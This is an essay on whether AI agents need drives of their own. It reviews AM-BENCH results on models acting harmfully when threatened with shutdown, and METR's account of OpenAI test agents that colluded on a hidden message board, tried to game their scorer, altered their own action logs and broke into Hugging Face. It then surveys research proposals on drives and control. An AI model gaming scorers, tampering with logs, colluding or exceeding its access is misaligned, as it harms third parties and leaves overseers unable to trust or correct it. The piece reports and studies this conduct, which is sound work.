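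The wording of the prompt had more influence. Over 400 scenarios, GPT-4.1 took 103 risky actions when the prompt described it as tolerant of risk and 68 when the prompt described it as averse to risk. Telling it to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour prevented a risky action in about 32 scenarios, but the model took one in about 20 others where it had previously behaved well. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same model can act differently when it runs the same scenario twice.

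In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative comparison because they also tested agents without the temptation. They wrote 35 scenarios, one for each combination of five threats and seven industries. The threats included shutdown, a change of goals and the loss of data or computing power. In each scenario, the agent started on two or three easy office tasks, then found in its email a threat to itself or its work and an opportunity to do something about it. Ten models each went through every scenario 25 times. For six of these models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model did something harmful.

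| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With neither a threat nor an opportunity, no model misbehaved more than 1.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of misbehaviour does not arise spontaneously. That conclusion is fair for short, trivially easy office tasks, but such tasks give an agent very little reason to do anything harmful.

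More surprisingly, the column for opportunity alone shows that Grok misbehaved almost as often without a threat as with one, and that GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly more often without one. So threats usually weren't what led these models to misbehave.

### Whether a staged test can reveal a motive

If the kitchen robot blocks the doorway when someone comes to switch it off, it may want to stay on as an end in itself, or it may only want to finish making the tea. It may also have learned from stories that robots in this position resist. Counting how often it blocks the door can't distinguish between these explanations.

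Other tests could distinguish protecting the task from wanting to stay on. If the robot steps aside once the tea is ready, it was protecting the task. If it disables the switch when nobody has threatened to turn it off, it more plausibly has a standing wish to stay on, especially if it gives up some of its own work to do so. The opportunity-only condition in *AM-BENCH* comes closest to this second test, but it shows only that an agent took an opportunity it had found. Neither study measured how hard an agent would search for such an opportunity, or what it would give up to use it.

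The two studies therefore measure how often a model does harm when a particular kind of pressure or opportunity is present. This rate still matters to employers, because real offices contain both. It also varies between models, which is encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in only about two of its 875 runs with both a threat and an opportunity, and its written reasoning almost always showed that it understood the situation, so an agent can recognise a temptation and decline it.

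A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. *AM-BENCH* tries to prevent this by hiding the threats in ordinary documents. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its situation was fictional, it took 75 risky actions in 400 scenarios, compared with 85 when they told it that its decisions had real consequences. Observations of agents that nobody tried to tempt are therefore especially valuable.

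### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 took part in the attack.

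Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness the agent had to exploit did not allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks came across each other when they started looking for ways to cheat.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any of their tasks, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so this standard of success existed only in the agents' own reasoning. Trying to meet it took them days of further work.

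The agents tried to make their targets easier, alter the records of their actions, and interfere with the grading. None of this gave them a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined. The attack on Hugging Face came from the same effort, as the agents hoped to find material from other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

### How sure METR is about the motive

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers.

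The agents gave this reason themselves, and other evidence supports it. They had been researching the scorer for days before the attack. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have helped them little. Activity against Hugging Face also dropped sharply after it failed to produce anything useful about the scorer, although many of the runs ended at about the same time.

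METR had good reasons to write "seemed". The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would act differently in the same position with one detail changed. And a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what produced its behaviour.

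Some of the numbers depend on the investigators' definitions. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions gave about 50%. The central finding is more reliable, because the agents' writing, their actions and the order of those actions all support it.

The agents also did things that cheating on their own tasks does not explain. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. METR attributes their participation partly to the belief that the research would be broadly useful and partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the results.

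An agent that cared only about its own score would be unlikely to volunteer for that. However, the agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left, and pressed those that believed they were already disqualified. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose.

Nobody planted a temptation in this incident, so it avoids the complaint that the temptations in staged tests are contrived. An impossible task, an automatic scorer and a shared system were enough to produce the behaviour. The incident may not have been isolated, since OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR did not examine those earlier cases or how training had produced the behaviour.

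### Agents that alter their own records and tools

Some of the agents replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so that the record could differ from what they had done. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had. All the cases it noticed were small trials, but it points out that more sophisticated ones would have been harder to detect.

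This weakens one of the simplest ways to check an agent's claims, comparing them with the log, which works only if the agent can't change the log. According to their written reasoning, the agents aimed to deceive the automatic scorer and not the people at OpenAI, but an altered transcript would also mislead a person reading it.

Some agents also crashed their own machines or lost the ability to use their tools during the experiments. If self-preservation had been their overriding aim, they would have been more careful.

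The message board also gave the agents a shared memory. Resetting an agent's machine would have left its messages on the board for others to read, and retraining a model would not erase what its agents had already written there. Agents that arrived during the attack joined in very quickly. A shared board could spread a mistaken belief about the scorer, and a plan to act on it, to hundreds of agents, whereas the false belief in one agent's notes on the island affected only that agent, hour after hour.

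After discovering that its agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### Exploration in the service of a task

In the July incident, hundreds of agents spent days investigating a hidden system to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get past it. Their behavior resembled uncontrolled curiosity, but they explored for the sake of a goal, much as the ideal Bayesian planner explores only to serve its task. Any agent with a goal has this reason to explore, even if its designers leave out a novelty bonus, and that reason is stronger when the agent can't reach its goal honestly.

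The same is true of the other harmful sub-goals in this evidence. The agents in *The Shadow Self* and *AM-BENCH* were doing office work, and the small models that inflated their own grades had been summarising news articles and doing arithmetic. The designers did not include a reward for novelty in any of these cases, so leaving one out does not prevent harmful sub-goals.

Curiosity may still add a risk of its own, as it seemed to when game-playing agents sought out danger and some island agents read the simulation's source code. To measure how much risk a curiosity bonus adds, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without one, give them the same impossible task, and count how often each group went outside the limits of the test.

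## What researchers propose, and where they disagree

Experiments can measure how a curiosity bonus affects a particular agent. But whether future agents should have drives of their own is partly a question about machines nobody has built, so researchers have to argue about it. No survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether autonomous agents need their own goals, or whether anyone should build agents that have them. We can therefore compare the arguments, but we can't say how many researchers accept each one.

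### Drives that the agent cannot change

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, proposed an agent with permanent built-in drives in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent has a world model, which predicts the states a plan would lead to, and a cost module, which scores each predicted state s:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s)$$

The intrinsic cost (IC) is a fixed formula for the agent's immediate discomfort. In a robot, it might rise when a motor overheats or the battery runs low, and LeCun suggests that it could also include curiosity and an aversion to people's pain. The trainable critic (TC) learns from experience to estimate future intrinsic cost. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest total cost.

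Suppose the kitchen robot could reach across a hot stove for a pan. Its arm is still cool, so the intrinsic cost is zero. If the critic has learned that half of such reaches end in a burn with an intrinsic cost of 10, it adds an expected cost of 5. Going around the stove has a cost of only 1, for battery power, so the robot takes that route.

Fixing the formula for a robot's intrinsic cost prevents one kind of wireheading, because a robot that could rewrite the formula could set the cost to zero and would then have no reason to leave a burning kitchen. But the designer has to get the formula right in advance.

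Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but doubts that anyone knows how to make them care about people (*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025). In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Penalising a robot for overheating is easy because a thermometer can measure its temperature, but penalising it for someone's pain is much harder. If the code penalises the robot whenever its microphone picks up a cry, the robot can reduce the penalty by leaving the room.

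### Rewards that people correct

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton would let an agent's reward change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. As Rafiee and Sutton summarise the reasoning in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an agent's data has to keep improving along with its abilities, and only its own experience can supply such data.

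In Silver and Sutton's scheme, a user sets a broad aim, such as getting fitter. The agent learns which measurements, such as heart rate or hours of sleep, should count towards that aim, and the user's feedback corrects what it learns. The user, rather than the agent, chooses the final goal, without anyone having to write it out in full.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports their arguments that this could be safe. Agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences, user feedback could refine the reward, and slow processes such as medical studies would limit the pace of change.

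But feedback can also teach an agent to conceal what it does. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for an empty sink, or −4 instead if the household complains about dirty pans in the oven. If the household finds the pans 30% of the time, hiding them earns −0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stop. But if it finds a hiding place that the household checks only 5% of the time, hiding them there earns 0.75 on average, so it learns to use that place.

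Byrnes thinks correction can sometimes work. In the discussion below his post, he predicts that AI companies will soon fix the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3, because training a model not to lie is much like training it to get mathematics right. That prediction now looks premature, since OpenAI's agents were still trying to deceive an automatic scorer in July 2026. His main concern is future systems in which reinforcement learning produces nearly all of the behaviour, whereas he says most behavioural tendencies in today's language models come from earlier training.

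Byrnes describes the human brain as a reinforcement learning system with innate drives, including something like a drive to feel liked and admired. He suggests that machines might need similar social and moral drives, whose strength programmers could adjust. One participant in the discussion asks why people don't form groups and admire one another all day, and what would happen if the world changed faster than programmers could edit a machine's drives.

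Byrnes replies that he does not yet fully understand human social instincts. On the second point, he says that people already entrust the future to each new generation without knowing what it will choose. The participant objects that later generations could repair earlier mistakes, whereas advanced AI might make a mistake permanent. Byrnes accepts this danger and defends the idea only as possibly the least bad plan available. He and LeCun both see a place for social drives, but they disagree mainly about whether anyone can specify them well enough.

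### Who controls the learning

A drive gives an agent something to pursue, but the agent also has to decide how to learn. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. Engineers choose the data, the training method and when to retrain, whereas children make many such choices from birth.

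The agent they propose has two learning systems, System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. A controller, System M, switches between them. System M monitors simpler signals than the images and movements the other two handle. It uses signals such as prediction error, low energy or a person's direct gaze to decide whether the agent should explore, plan, watch someone or replay old memories. The kitchen robot might explore a new drawer until its predictions improved, then stop to watch when someone pointed at the kettle.

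Intrinsic reward has a supporting role in this design. System A's prediction errors can reward System B for exploring, which gives System A better data. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards have had limited use in robotics.

System M's rules stay fixed throughout the agent's life, like an instinct. A search modelled on evolution finds them:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

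Here φ is the agent's "genetic code", which sets up all three systems at birth. A<sub>0</sub> to A<sub>K</sub> and B<sub>0</sub> to B<sub>K</sub> are the successive states of the two learning systems, and 𝓛 is the score for the agent's whole life, where lower is better. Designers write only the score and the environments. The search for the best reward for simulated animals worked similarly.

The search would take a huge amount of computation, because each agent's life provides only one data point and the method needs millions. Simulating a million agents for one year each, at a thousand times normal speed, would take ten thousand computers about five weeks. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away.

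Language-model agents already do some of what Dupoux and colleagues say is missing. The agents on the simulated island chose what to practise and learned from their own notes. The researchers know of other methods that let a model adapt while in use, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system, since a child can learn an entire language just by living. That is a fair point about how much these agents learn, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a built-in drive to choose what to learn.

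They also warn that an agent built to their design could go wrong by pursuing substitute goals, as animals sometimes do. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but animals act on substitutes such as exploration and play, which can lead to addiction or self-harm when the substitutes no longer suit the surroundings. Their suggested precautions include auditing System M and keeping the ability to constrain it, which should be easier if its rules don't change.

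Liu and van der Schaar (2025) would give the agent more control over how it learns. They argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent cannot keep improving across many kinds of task unless it can assess its own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and revise its methods based on the results. "Intrinsic" here means that the agent makes these decisions while it learns, even if people built and instructed it. The agent does not need an intrinsic reward.

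Their reason is that a fixed routine eventually stops suiting the agent. A method that works for mathematics may fail for fine movement, and a method that suits a beginner may not suit an expert. They compare three existing systems that give the agent progressively more control:

- *STaR* trained a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. People fixed the rest of the procedure.
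- *Voyager* chose its own tasks in the game *Minecraft* and did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. It used the same method to learn every skill.
- *Generative Agents* simulated the inhabitants of a small world, who reflected on their experiences and changed their plans.

The agents with more control seemed to develop more varied and novel abilities. But the three systems did different things, so the comparison can't show that self-direction caused the difference. Liu and van der Schaar call these observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

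Self-direction also depends on accurate self-assessment, which current agents often lack. The island agent's mistaken notes, for example, kept it from climbing. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that language models misjudge their abilities, but reply that people do too. They suggest training an agent's self-assessment on human judgements before gradually giving it more control.

This argument only partly explains the collapse of models trained on their own confidence. Liu and van der Schaar could blame a rigid routine, since people had set the rule that rewarded confidence and the models couldn't change it. But an agent free to change the rule would still have needed answers from an outside source to notice that its accuracy was falling.

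They don't recommend complete freedom either, because an agent with sole control of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. One compromise they propose is that people set the broad objectives and constraints while the agent manages its learning within them. They would also limit learning by exploration to contained test environments until monitoring is reliable. That is sensible, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

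The two papers therefore disagree about how much of the learning process should stay fixed. A permanent controller is easier to audit, but any mistakes in its original design remain. An agent that can revise its methods can correct such mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones after the last audit.

### Standards of the agent's own

Rafiee and Sutton set a much stricter requirement for autonomy. They draw on enactivism, a view in cognitive science that treats perceiving and thinking as active engagement with the world. A living thing has to maintain itself, so events can go well or badly for it whether or not anyone has defined success. For example, lack of water is bad for a fish even though no one has given it a reward function.

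They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and where its standard of success comes from.

| Approach | How the system evaluates itself | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It doesn't; people supply the right answers | Human labels |
| Classical planning | It checks whether it has met set conditions | Goals specified in advance |
| Control systems | It measures its distance from a target at each moment | The designer's target |
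| Reinforcement learning | It judges actions by their later consequences | The designer's reward function |
| Intrinsic motivation | It uses signals such as learning progress | Partly the agent's own experience |

Rafiee and Sutton regard intrinsic motivation as a step towards autonomy, but say that full autonomy "remains unrealized". A curious robot computes its own reward, but nothing goes wrong for the robot itself if it stops learning. The rewards in Silver and Sutton's proposal would also fall short of this standard, although Sutton co-wrote both papers.

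Some researchers group large language models with supervised learning because, in their view, such models cannot evaluate their output without external signals. This claim is too strong, since some models can predict better than chance which tasks they will complete before they start, although their judgements improve when they have something external to check against.

A bigger difficulty is that Rafiee and Sutton do not say what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. They ask whether it would involve battery charge, intact hardware or learned skills, and whether a software agent with tools has a body. Until someone answers these questions, researchers cannot test whether an agent meets the requirement.

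Requiring a machine to keep itself running would also create a safety problem. A robot whose basic standard of success was its own continued operation would have a reason to resist being switched off, even after finishing its work.

### Whether useful agents have to be dangerous

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that this kind of danger comes with general intelligence. Nobody can write a goal that covers every situation or rules out every harm, so a generally intelligent agent has to produce many of its own sub-goals as it works. Minai lists thirteen attributes such an agent would need, including self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning, and claims that even a robot waiter would need all of them. An agent with these attributes would also be able to deceive, disobey and do harm.

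The argument does not adequately justify its move from sub-goals to self-motivation. The research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own steps on long tasks, but people still decide the purpose of the work. The staged office tests also cast doubt on a simple trade-off between usefulness and safety, because some capable models often did harm while others, given the same incentives, almost never did.

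Minai could reply that an office test is far simpler than the open world, and that most current agents still work on specific tasks. That would mean the evidence doesn't count against his claim, but also that no one has properly tested it yet.

He concludes that people should aim for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what people expect of one another and of trained animals. But with many agents, even rare failures add up. On a platform like Anthropic's, which handled more than a billion agent decisions in August, one unacceptable decision in a million would mean over a thousand a month.

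Minai would teach values in stages from the start of training, as people do with children. He compares the usual practice, training a model on vast amounts of data and correcting it afterwards, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would also make agents more like animals, including in their drives, so that people could understand them. But he counts self-preservation and dominance-seeking among animal drives, so designers would have to choose which drives to copy. He expects kill switches to be futile, and says that people must either live with the risk or hope that true general intelligence never arrives.

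### Machines that answer questions but don't act

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues believe that unchecked agency could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose another option, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of uncertainty. If asked whether there are mugs in a closed cupboard, it might say that the chance is 60%, but it would not open the cupboard to find out.

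The theory of knowledge-seeking agents makes this restriction look attractive, because an agent that acts in order to learn may take the dishwasher apart. But acting is also one of the best ways to learn. Dupoux and colleagues note that systems which learn only by observation struggle to distinguish correlation from causation. Rafiee and Sutton give the example of a model that has learned the order of traffic lights and can predict the next colour, but has no information about how to fix a broken light or stop the traffic.

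People could carry out experiments for a Scientist AI. That would be slower, but a person would decide whether each experiment was worth the risk. A more serious problem is that someone could turn the system into part of an agent by connecting it to a robot and repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents, so their proposal doesn't require everyone else to stop building agents.

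Margaret Mitchell and colleagues accept agents with limited autonomy, but in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) they argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by checking the report against other warning systems.

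Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits people have set. Such an agent might still pursue a goal that a person gave it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A ban on curiosity rewards would therefore not satisfy Mitchell and colleagues.

The practical objection is that people cannot check everything that limited agents do. At Anthropic, human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that an automatic monitor flags. Mitchell and colleagues could take this as a reason to use fewer agents, while Minai would take it as evidence that human supervision can't keep up. The review rate is consistent with both conclusions.

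### Freedom within limits

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman discuss the conflict between control and creativity in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). An open-ended system is valuable because it produces things its designers didn't foresee, which also makes its mistakes hard to foresee. A kitchen robot that isn't allowed to use heat is safer but will not invent a new way to cook. The island agents showed both creativity and a lack of control. They discovered an unplanned way to throw blocks, and in early runs some of them read the simulation's source code.

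Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether people can predictably control such creativity without losing what makes it useful, but they don't offer a finished solution.

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), by Gianluca Baldassarre and others, proposes to limit a robot's choice of goals by giving it a human purpose, which is something its designers or users want, such as a kitchen ready for cooking. The robot represents this purpose internally as one or more "desires", such as clear worktops. It then sets itself particular goals, such as putting one pan in one drawer, and practises those that serve its desires.

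This addresses a weakness of curiosity, which can lead a robot to learn things that nobody needs. It also gives people two places to look for mistakes. The desire may misrepresent the purpose, for example if it is for clear worktops even while someone is chopping onions. Or the goal may fit the desire badly, for example if the robot clears the worktop by pushing everything onto the floor.

Giving a robot a purpose makes it more likely to practise something useful, but doesn't make the practice safe. A robot could learn to handle knives for a good purpose and still injure someone while learning. Handing exploration over to a human mentor addresses this risk more directly. Van Lier and colleagues add that an intended purpose can limit the settings in which a robot works, though it doesn't determine what the robot will learn there.

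They therefore want designers to go beyond asking how closely a robot matches human values and also ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. They set three conditions.

- The risk must be limited. This depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, but also on who is exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether many small harms could add up.
- Someone must be able to justify it publicly. Even a small risk may be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users who had no say.
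- The assessment must remain modifiable. Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children as summers get hotter, and a robot's surroundings can change too.

To meet these conditions, a robot would pass through four stages, the last of which is private use.

1. Developers test its abilities and make its appearance match them. A robot without sight, for example, should not have eyes.
2. Experts decide where it can work, and send it back for changes if the remaining risk is too high.
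3. An organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces it gradually and weeds out unacceptable behaviour.
4. Private users receive it, with limits on what it can learn based on the results of the third stage.

Van Lier and colleagues compare this with how people live with animals. Nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do, but its body and past behaviour give people a good idea of its abilities. Minai also uses animals as a model, but he expects artificial general intelligence to be far harder to understand than any animal unless designers deliberately make it more natural. If he is right, the experts in the second stage may not know which dangers to look for.

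The fourth stage's limits on learning have to be enforced while the robot continues to learn, which brings back much of the technical difficulty that the framework was meant to avoid. Van Lier and colleagues propose to keep monitoring the robot and updating its limits, but they leave open who would be responsible for overseeing the stages.

They also leave open whether the framework would work for language-model agents. A robot can spend months in one museum before it reaches a home, but the agents in the July incident went from finding one another to attacking Hugging Face in less than a week. That pace would give a committee very little time to reconsider the risk.
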